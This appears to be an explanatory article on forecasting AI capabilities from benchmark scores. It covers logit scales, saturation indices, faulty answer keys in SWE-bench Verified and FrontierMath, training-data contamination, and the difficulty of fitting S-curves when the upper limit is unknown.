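# Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmarks that run out

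## What a benchmark score measures and why its scale ends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models. A typical one, GPQA Diamond, has 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Domain experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% right on the larger set of 448 questions that Diamond comes from. Skilled outsiders got 34%, with access to the open web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Diamond keeps the hardest of these questions, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39% on it when the test came out.

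Companies quote such scores in press releases, and they also appear in regulatory filings and public rankings, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes. Forecasters usually use them for trend extrapolation. They plot the scores of frontier models, those among the most capable when released, against their release dates, fit a line or curve, and extend it into the future. Safety policy may come to rely on such trends. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes an alarm level at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, with the trend fitted to benchmark scores. It calls for a benchmark with several years of scores that is not close to saturation, the state in which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them reliably. Few tests meet both requirements, since most benchmarks saturate within years or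 even months of their introduction, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### Floors and ceilings

A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, but models can still differ in ability when they score at either limit. Ho and colleagues give an example for each end of the scale. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. On WinoGrande, an older and much easier test of everyday reasoning, the later OpenAI models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right, although they also differ in capability. Statisticians call these floor and ceiling effects. A score of 0% means that even the easiest task in the set was too hard, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on easier tasks. Likewise, a score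 of 100% doesn't show how well a model would do on harder ones.

The usable range of scores is often narrower than 0 to 100%. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%, and errors in a test's answer key can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. A model can also score below the guessing rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes this to formatting, since a model that doesn't give its answer in the required form gets no credit for the question, even if it could have answered correctly. A very low score is therefore poor evidence of very low ability.

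### Steady progress on a bounded scale

To see what a bounded scale does to a trend, it helps to have a second scale without ends. Let p be the probability that a model answers a question correctly. The odds of success are p/(1−p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is zero at 50%, falls without limit as p approaches 0% and rises without limit as p approaches 100%, so it stretches the two ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8 to 99. Solving the formula for p gives the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the logit. This S-shaped curve rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards an upper limit. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, is at 50%.

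Now suppose that ability rises by exactly one logit a year, with no speeding up or slowing down at all.

| Year | Ability (logits) | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 95% | 7 |

The models improve at a constant rate throughout, but their annual gains in score vary. In year 2 the gain rises from 15 points to 23, and someone looking at the scores may well report an acceleration. By year 5 the gains have shrunk to 15 and then 7, and the same person could report that progress is running out. Counting wrong answers gives yet another impression, because they fall from 27 in a hundred in year 3 to 12 in year 4 and 5 in year 5, so each year removes more than half of those that were left.

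The example's conclusion follows from its assumption of a logistic link between ability and score, which real tests only approximate. Ho and colleagues chose the same shape for their model because benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-curve against both time and computing power. The curve's steepness depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Guessing puts a floor under scores, which compresses the curve further. On a four-option test, the six scores above would become roughly 34, 45, 62, 80, 91 and 96%.

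People who ignore the scale of such a curve can easily make three errors. The first is to project the score past 100%. An exponential through the first two scores in the table gives 61% in year 2 and 137% in year 3. A straight line through the steep middle is more accurate for a while but reaches 119% in year 5. The second error is to read the flattening at the top as a slowdown in the models' progress. The third is to treat a full score as the end of progress, when ability can keep improving beyond what the questions test.

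### An exponential curve through GPQA Diamond

Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing*, from March 2026, is a recent example of the error of projecting past a test's maximum score. Mollick argued that AI ability was improving exponentially and illustrated this with charts of four tests. The best models had by then reached 94% on GPQA Diamond. Mollick drew an exponential curve through the scores and wrote that the tests showed few signs of slowing, "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test".

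That proviso is important. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply from the same month, pointed out that the dashed curve on the GPQA chart climbs to 100% at the end of 2025 and then abruptly goes flat, because scores can't exceed 100%. The curve also lies above the actual scores of the latest eight models. Points that all fall on one side of a fitted curve are a standard sign of a bad fit, and the reply argues that a straight line would fit better and a logistic curve better still. The chart for GDPval, a test in which industry experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals, would soon have had the same problem. Its curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April.

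Later results support the reply on this point. The best score on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, was 95.45% on 1 September 2026, eight months after the exponential had reached the top of the scale. The company no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated.

But the reply then makes the opposite mistake by treating the flattening scores, taken at face value, as evidence of "slowing improvement in AI over time". The table above shows why that does not follow, and so do the leaderboard's figures. GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 50.25%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 91.67%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) holds the record of 95.45%. In percentage points, the pace fell from about 2.3 a month over the first eighteen months to about 1.3 a month over the next three. In logits, it rose from about 0.13 a month to about 0.22.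 The two Gemini models differ by only seven or eight questions, which is too few to show that progress sped up, but the direction of the change depends on the scale used. No model on the list had beaten the February score by September, but a faulty answer key could explain that as easily as a real stall in progress.

### Whether ability has a unit

If the answer depends on the scale, one would like to know which scale is right. There may not be one.

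Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the psychologist S. S. Stevens's general classification of measurement scales. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, so any change to the scores that keeps their order loses no information. Equal steps on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Only a ratio scale, such as training time or energy use, has a true zero and therefore supports "twice as much". Perrier classes a leaderboard as ordinal because it shows that model A is better than model B, "but not by how much".

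A percentage score has a true zero, so 20% is twice as many correct answers as 10%, but it does not show twice the ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares this with a school test, where a pupil who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores four. The value of a given gain in score also depends on the job. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. For a system meant to make scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and raising it further a bonus. Some abilities, such as sprinting, have a natural unit, but AI ability seems closer to skill at football, which does not. Lewis remarks that a sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, whereas nobody has much idea what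 a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would look like.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob traces the distortion to how people assemble tests. On FrontierMath, which had 300 problems at the time, a jump of 20 percentage points could mean either that a new training method had improved mathematical skill across the board or that a model had learned one trick that solved 60 similar problems, and the total score would not show which. Vaintrob also asks how to rank a model that solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier against one that solves 60% and 5%.

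Switching to logits does not solve this problem. A logit measures the odds of answering these particular questions, and the shape of a trend still depends on whether we plot the odds or their logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows this with chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Judged on the same games, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Likewise, in the table above, ability rises by one unit a year in one column and multiplies by about 2.7 in the next. A claim that capability is doubling must therefore specify which quantity doubles. When Mollick writes of "a steady doubling of capability" in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (June 2026), that quantity is the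 hours of work a model can do from a single prompt. This is a real quantity, but doubling it need not mean doubling ability.

Readers of Lewis's essay pointed out that different measures of AI models tend to rise together, which suggests that they all track something real. Lewis agrees that this supports a general sense of "more capable", but denies that it lets us convert a given percentage of score into a given percentage of performance at anything else. Another commenter proposed taking logarithms, which turns some of the steepest trends into straight lines but leaves open whether ability scales with the original quantity or with its logarithm.

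If the objection is right, a benchmark chart can't support the claim that "AI became twice as capable this year" or that "AI ability is growing more slowly". The objection applies much less to forecasts of the score itself, because whether some model will answer 90% of a given set of questions by a given date has a definite answer, whatever one thinks about units. Vaintrob accepts that benchmarks can rank models loosely and mark milestones, but advises against extending their trendlines at all. That advice goes further than the argument requires, since a trendline can be a reasonable guide to next year's score even if it doesn't show how much ability that score will represent.

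### The end of the test and the end of the ability

A test ceiling is the highest score anyone can reach on a benchmark. The people who wrote the test set it when they chose the questions and the answer key, and they can raise it by writing harder questions. They have no control over the capability limit, which is the level, if there is one, at which the underlying ability would itself stop growing.

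Ord lists several places where such a limit might lie. Training data may lack the information that some skills need. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could do with the same computing power. Beyond these, intelligence itself may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Some of these limits are far higher than others, and we can't tell from a benchmark score which one, if any, is near.

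The two are easy to confuse because both can produce an S-curve. In the table, ability rises in a straight line for ever and the S comes entirely from the percentage scale. Ord describes the other route with the equation for logistic growth,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the ability itself, k sets the speed of growth, and K is the level at which growth ends. While A is small the second term hardly counts and growth is close to exponential. As A approaches K the second term cancels the first, and the ability levels off. Here the plateau belongs to the models, and a harder test would still find it.

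Scores that flatten just under 100% fit either explanation. A plateau at 60% on a test whose remaining questions are sound would suggest that the models have reached a limit, though perhaps only a limit of the current method of building them. Even a perfect score leaves room for a great deal of further progress. Ord illustrates this with the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. If a system's reliability on some class of tasks reaches 100%, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but this would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Other systems could still solve much harder problems of the same kind, or solve the same ones with far less computing power.

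## How benchmarks saturate and where their real ceiling lies

A benchmark can stop being useful well before any model gets every question right. If the five best models score between 88% and 91% on a few hundred questions, chance alone could produce differences of that size, so their order means little. Researchers have long called such benchmarks saturated without agreeing on a definition. Some meant that models had reached human level, some that scores had hit a fixed maximum, and others that the leading models no longer differed measurably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) bases an index on the last of these definitions and computes it for 60 benchmarks.

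### Saturation and stagnation

Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also close to the highest score that seems reachable. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark is only stagnant.

If the five best models all score about 40% on a test with sound questions, their scores are too close to rank them reliably. But more than half the test is still unsolved, and a new way of building models could spread the scores out again. Akhtar and colleagues note that scores did spread out when models that reason at length or use tools arrived. Forecasters should therefore distinguish a stagnant benchmark like this one, which can still register a large jump in ability, from a saturated one, which has almost no room left to do so.

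The definition does not use human performance because good human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models that pass the human score can still differ from one another. GPQA Diamond continued to separate models long after they had passed the 65% that experts scored on the larger GPQA question set.

### The index, step by step

The calculation uses the scores of the five best models on a leaderboard, in particular the highest, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅. Akhtar and colleagues chose five because most of their leaderboards covered only five to seven recent, highly capable models. Using fewer makes the results unstable, and using more starts to bring in outdated models.

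The first step is to estimate how uncertain each score is. A score is an average over a limited number of questions, and another set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / m )

In the textbook formula m is the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, for a reason explained below. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models combines the two uncertainties:

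SE(gap) = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap), is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by its standard error. The index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. The paper calls a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

On an invented leaderboard with 400 questions, the five best models score 91, 90, 89.5, 89 and 88%. Using the square root of 400, which is 20, as the sample size gives a standard error of 6.4 points for the best model and 7.3 for the fifth, or 9.7 combined. The gap between these two models is 3 points, so R = 3/9.7 = 0.31. The index is exp(−R²) = 0.91, which counts as very high saturation.

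Now suppose the five models had scored 12, 11, 10.5, 10 and 9% instead, leaving almost the whole test unsolved. The product s(1 − s) is the same for 12% as for 88%, and for 9% as for 91%, so every step gives the same result and the index is again 0.91.

The index doesn't distinguish the two cases because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. In effect, it measures only the first condition of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a tight cluster at a low score doesn't mean the task is solved. In one of their examples, LiveBench, a mixed test whose makers regularly replace the questions, gets an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79%, while Math-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, gets 0.92 with its top five models between 98.2 and 99.2%.

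The best observed score can be a very misleading ceiling, as it was for GPQA Diamond. In the paper's data, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. For those scores and the test's 198 questions, the formula gives an index of 0.88, which counts as high saturation. The record has since risen to 95.45%, nearly eight points above the supposed ceiling of 87.7%.

### How much depends on the square root

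Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with its square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the textbook formula, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors, and even a trivial gap between models would make them look unsaturated. But the square root also makes the index greatly exaggerate the statistical noise in an ordinary test. On the invented leaderboard at the top of the scale, using n = 400 instead of its square root, 20, cuts the standard error of the gap from 9.7 points to 2.2. R rises to 1.39 and the index drops from 0.91 to 0.15, which counts as low in the paper's classification.

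The next table does the same for five benchmarks that the paper works through. The last column gives the result of the index formula with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between 1st and 5th (points) | R | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.51 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
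| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 1.23 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The index classes LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as highly saturated, but the textbook formula would put it at the other end of the scale. By that formula, its gap of 3.9 points is nearly three standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

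The textbook formula isn't obviously right either. It accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test, while leaderboards also differ in their prompts, graders and other settings. One could defend the square root as a crude allowance for that extra noise, but the labels depend on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% kept the same label. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% kept the same label. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how close two benchmarks are to exhaustion than for counting how many benchmarks are exhausted.

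### The study of 60 benchmarks

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks in total. The researchers kept text-only tests with clear scoring, a reasonably current leaderboard and, in most cases, appearances in at least five reports. They then added others to cover scarce types of test. Twenty-three people recorded each benchmark's properties.

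Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (nearly half) were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. A different standard error would have changed how many counted as highly saturated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, though the raw increase was not statistically significant. The share rose from 42.9% among those released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. In a regression that controlled for the other properties, age had one of the two most consistent effects, and the paper's conclusions rely heavily on it. Once the researchers allowed for age, neither of the popularity measures (citations and appearances in developers' reports) was significantly associated with saturation.

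The figures compare young and old benchmarks at a single moment rather than tracking each one over time. They probably also omit some of the most saturated benchmarks, because the study required a current leaderboard and people stop updating leaderboards for tests that no longer separate models. If so, age has a larger effect than the raw comparison suggests.

Test size was the other factor with a consistent effect, and larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap between models. A larger test is still useful because it can detect smaller differences. But if the questions are easy, the extra size won't help for long, because every strong model will get nearly all of them right.

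The researchers had expected several design choices to delay saturation but found no detectable effect for most of them. Tests with open-ended answers (31 of the 60) resisted saturation no better than those with fixed options (28). Tests built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, which could explain the difference.

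Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference either, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed even a substantial effect and is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

The study's most encouraging result is that tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. The paper's example is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. This may not last, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

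### When the tests are wrong

The index avoids having to estimate the true ceiling by using the best score so far. Errors in the answer key can push that ceiling below 100%, and finding it requires checking the test itself. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems for 40 of their 60 benchmarks. These problems include wrong answers and ambiguous questions, but also leaked test material and unbalanced data. The count doesn't show how many points a solver would lose because of them.

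SWE-bench Verified allows a better estimate. It has 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that repairs it. Automated tests that the model can't see check whether the change works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became the new benchmark.

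OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

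The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

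OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, or roughly 16.4% of the full 500. The other 362 tasks are less of a concern because o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution. If nobody could pass the faulty tasks from the description alone, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the best model was already within three points of it.

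FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. When it came out, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of them were faulty. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the automatic grader for one had marked correct answers from five model configurations as wrong, and that the other had an error in its problem statement. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and most of the flags looked valid, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

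The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a final count of 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Some of these errors may not have affected the score. But if a third of the problems really were fatally flawed, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two-thirds on the old version, unless some wrong answers happened to match the key.

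The first estimate of 7% was therefore far too low. This is a reason to be cautious about any published error rate, especially for a very difficult test. A mistake in the answer key is easy to spot when the question is school-level, but checking thoroughly is slow when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. While models fail most of the problems, one more failure attracts little attention. The mistakes become noticeable only when models are good enough to give correct answers that don't match the key.

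### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, pushes scores up, unlike wrong answer keys, which hold them down. Developers train models on text from the internet, where public benchmarks are often posted with their solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. If the answers were in the training data of all the leading models, those models will get similarly high scores, and the benchmark will saturate whether or not they have mastered the underlying skill.

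OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. That is correct, and the model could hardly have worked it out from the task.

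The company then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to look for memorised details. All three models revealed some. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix for one task from only its identification number.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, and memory could have helped with other tasks too. Contamination also makes the estimated ceiling of 84% less firm, because that estimate assumes a solver who has only the task description. A model that remembers the original fix can score higher.

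Benchmarks can saturate because the training data contains test material, because developers tune their models to the style of a popular benchmark without using its questions, or because models become good at the task. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated exposure drives much of the convergence in older tests, but they say their data can't identify the cause. A test that really is private rules out the first explanation. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems are secret, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of the set.

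### What an unknown ceiling does to a trend

The previous section converted scores into logits on the assumption that a perfect solver would get 100%. If the real ceiling is c, the conversion becomes

x = ln( s / (c − s) )

where s is the score. The formula compares the questions a model gets right with the sound questions it gets wrong, and it leaves out those that nobody could get right. At x = 0 the model solves half the sound questions.

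If a model gets 85 of 100 test questions right and all the questions are sound, its odds of success are 85 to 15, or 1.7 logits. If ten of the questions are faulty and the model was marked wrong on all ten, it missed only five sound questions, so its odds on the sound ones are 85 to 5, or 2.8 logits.

| Score | Logits, ceiling 100% | Logits, ceiling 95% | Logits, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
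| 70% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

A benchmark's ceiling hardly matters to a forecast when scores are around 50%, but it matters more than anything else when they are near the top. A rise from 80% to 88% is a gain of 0.6 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 1.7 if it is 90%, so the same two scores could indicate modest or very rapid progress.

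On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown. The gain is 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, but about 1.25 if it is 83.6%, as the audit implies. A ceiling of 85% would reduce the gain to about 1.0, and that 1.4-point difference is well within the audit's uncertainty. Some of the rise may also have come from memorization, which would make these figures too high. The flattening scores were therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, but the data are not good enough to determine the true rate of progress.

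### The 70% figure for FrontierMath

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The figure of about 70% that readers may have heard as the test's limit was never an estimate of its ceiling, so the 94% score does not show that models broke through that ceiling.

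Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) examines how many FrontierMath problems the existing models could solve at all, given many attempts. The best score on a single run at the time was 29%. Lucky guesses were not a concern, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

The researchers ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in a typical run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems. As a check, they gave it 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. This doesn't rule out a small chance of success on each attempt. If a problem takes ten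 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

They then pooled these runs with all their others, from several models. Together the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57%. More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a model that could search the web, might add another 7 points. The researchers had no good way to estimate the gain from the remaining models, so they assumed it would be about as large as ChatGPT Agent's, roughly 6 points, which brought the total to 70%. Epoch AI described this last step as guesswork.

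The figure was therefore a guess about what the models of October 2025, not later ones, could ever solve with unlimited attempts. The same article even projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The researchers allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which implies that the test's ceiling is about 90%, and thought another 20% were sound but probably out of reach for the time being.

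Later models' scores above 70% therefore don't contradict the estimate. The score of 94% exceeds the implied ceiling of 90%, but the test had been corrected by then. Todd doesn't say which version the score refers to, but it is almost certainly the corrected one, since a model could hardly get 94% on a test with fatal errors in a third of its problems. The corrected version's ceiling is evidently very high, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, missing about one of its 43 problems.

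The implied ceiling of 90% was also too high, because the old version had far more errors than the researchers had allowed for. Some of the 125 problems that no model had solved were probably impossible as written. Similarly, more than half of the tasks that o3 kept failing in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be faulty. Epoch AI's experiment could not distinguish problems that were too hard for the models from problems with wrong answers in the key, because the models would fail both repeatedly.

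The correction also affects the trend. If a third of the old problems were impossible to pass, a model that scored 40% at the end of 2025 was solving about 60% of the sound ones. If the repaired problems were no harder than the rest, it might have scored close to 60% on the corrected test without improving. In that case, about 20 of the 54 points between 40% and 94% came from repairs to the test.

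## Fitting a growth curve when the upper limit is unknown

A percentage score can't rise above 100%, so anyone fitting an S-curve to benchmark scores knows roughly where the curve must end, even if errors in the test make the exact ceiling uncertain. Some measures of AI progress have no maximum. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. If the time horizon is eventually going to level off, a forecaster has to estimate the upper limit from the data, and early data contain almost no information about it.

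### Three unknowns and two clues

The standard S-curve for growth over time has three parameters:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the upper limit, k is the steepness, and t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which y reaches half of L. The midpoint is also the inflection point. This curve solves the logistic growth equation from the first section, with L in place of K.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to

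y(t) ≈ L e^(−k t₀) × e^(kt)

which is plain exponential growth. At this stage the data show how fast y is growing, which gives k, and how high it is, which gives the product L e^(−k t₀). They can't separate L from t₀. A limit ten times higher, with a midpoint 3.3 doublings later, produces the same early curve. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, that delay is a little under two years.

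The table compares uncapped growth with two logistic curves that start out the same way.

| Uncapped growth | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

Suppose two logistic curves start with the same exponential growth but have limits of 100 and 1,000. When uncapped growth would have reached 10, the curves are at 9.1 and 9.9, and few measurements of AI ability are precise enough to tell those apart. When it would have reached 100, they are at 50 and 91, an obvious difference, but the lower curve is already at its midpoint. A logistic curve falls short of uncapped growth by the fraction of its limit that it has reached, so at 9% of the limit the shortfall is 9%. Even a shortfall of that size is hard to detect, because the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential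 will account for much of the gap.

With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to determine all three parameters, but only if the process is exactly logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which growth is purely exponential until y reaches half its limit, and only then starts to slow. Curves with different limits coincide exactly until the one with the lower limit starts to slow, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before then couldn't distinguish them. The paper also reports simulated epidemics in a population of two groups with different immunity and incubation times. Two quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the early cases carried no information about the group that would matter later.

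### Which way the fits go wrong

Fitting software returns an upper limit whether or not the data show one, and estimates from early data tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits put the inflection point close to the forecast date and the limit at about twice the current level. These errors occur together because a logistic curve is at half its limit at the inflection point. In one of their simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection point kept moving later with the forecast date until the real one occurred.

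Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same bias after fitting 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves over 22 years. Whichever program is used, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Modis compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest limit. Even so, a forecast made this way for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

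Other forecasts have missed by much more. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues were writing, the actual count was at least ten times that. Forecasters have also been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, even though oil is finite and production data are plentiful. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a limit fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets resistance very early.

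Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to find out how much data is needed to estimate the upper limit. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error on the limit will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. But a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing the limit, and the rule assumes that the process is logistic.

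Sandberg and colleagues ran a smaller test using only data from before the midpoint. They estimated the limit from five noisy points on the early part of a curve whose true limit was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These figures look better than they should, because the method assumed from the start that the limit lay between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. Forecasters of AI progress have no such range to start from. The true limit was also in the middle of the assumed range, so data with no information would have given an average estimate of 1 as well.

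### Where a benchmark's S-curve comes from

Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve too, but for a different reason. Suppose a test has 100 tasks at seven levels of difficulty, most of them at the middle levels, and models master one more level every year.

| Year | Tasks at the newly mastered level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 10 | 13% |
| 3 | 22 | 35% |
| 4 | 30 | 65% |
| 5 | 22 | 87% |
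| 6 | 10 | 97% |
| 7 | 3 | 100% |

Steady progress produces an S-shaped curve, as in the first section's table. The curve is steep in year 4 because the test has many tasks of medium difficulty, and it flattens in year 6 because the test has few hard ones. If the test had the same number of tasks at every level, the same models' scores would have risen in a straight line. If the test's makers had added an eighth and a ninth level, scores would have kept rising for two more years.

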